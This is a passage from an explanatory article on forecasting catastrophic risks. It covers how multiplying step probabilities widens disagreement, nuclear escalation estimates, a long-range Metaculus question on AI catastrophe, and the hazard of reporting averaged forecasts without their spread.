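Part of the spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps, which turns a tenfold disagreement about each step into a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. Someone who gives each step a 10 percent chance gets one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 percent gets one in ten billion. Kwong and colleagues suspect that some of the tiniest estimates don't really differ, since they all amount to "this won't happen". But they attribute the general spread to deep disagreement about how escalation works, not to the method.

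The exercise did reveal confidence and disagreement that the discussion had hidden. Most participants said it was very hard to know how a crisis would escalate, and from the discussion alone they might have concluded that they shared the same uncertainty. But their numbers implied, on average, a 70 to 75 percent chance that an all-out war would come about by one particular route out of 16. They also disagreed about which route, naming between five and eight different ones for each crisis.

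Participants' estimates had less effect on their policy advice. When Kwong and colleagues told participants which step mattered most according to those estimates, many struggled to think of a way to make it less likely. They tended to recommend the policies they would have recommended before the workshop.

### What unscored forecasts are good for

The American study can't be scored until its system appears, and the Carnegie estimates can be scored only in circumstances that will hopefully never arise. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs a question about AI reducing the human population below 5,000 with four nearer-term indicators. The question is due to close in 2100, so most of the people answering it will not live to see their scores.

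Such forecasts may still be worth making because they show where people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* argues that correcting someone else's flawed model is much easier than building one from nothing. The officer could take the researcher's chain of events, from automated research to new weapons to a changed balance, and put their own probability on each step. The two might find that they agree about the research and differ only on how long armed forces take to change. They could then write a short-term question about only that step. The American study offers similar starting points because its participants gave reasons that others can check, such as whether Congress is willing to pay.

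The argument against relying on these forecasts is that a numerical estimate can be mistaken for knowledge. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares the tournament's long-range forecasts to opinion polls, which measure belief. The comparison also applies to the 34 percent average in the American study, which came from 11 people. Replacing one participant who answered 10 percent with another who answered 70 would have moved that average by more than five points.

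Officials act on such numbers. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, explained the reluctance to send long-range weapons to Ukraine partly by saying that even a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use from 5 to 15 percent was extremely serious. The decision may have been wise, but when eight forecasters with excellent records estimated in March 2022 the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, their answers spanned seven orders of magnitude. Given that spread, nobody could be confident of telling a 5 percent risk from a 15 percent one.

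The danger of false precision is greatest when an average is reported without the estimates behind it. Kwong and colleagues recommend that intelligence agencies give decision-makers the range of individual forecasts, and that leaders ask their advisers, separately if possible, which path to war they think most likely. Advisers who agree on a probability but for different reasons are less sure than they look. A minister told only "34 percent" from the American study would learn less than one told that the forecasters averaged 28 percent and the experts 40 percent, that both groups were very unsure, and that a Pentagon takeover of a finished system would not have counted.
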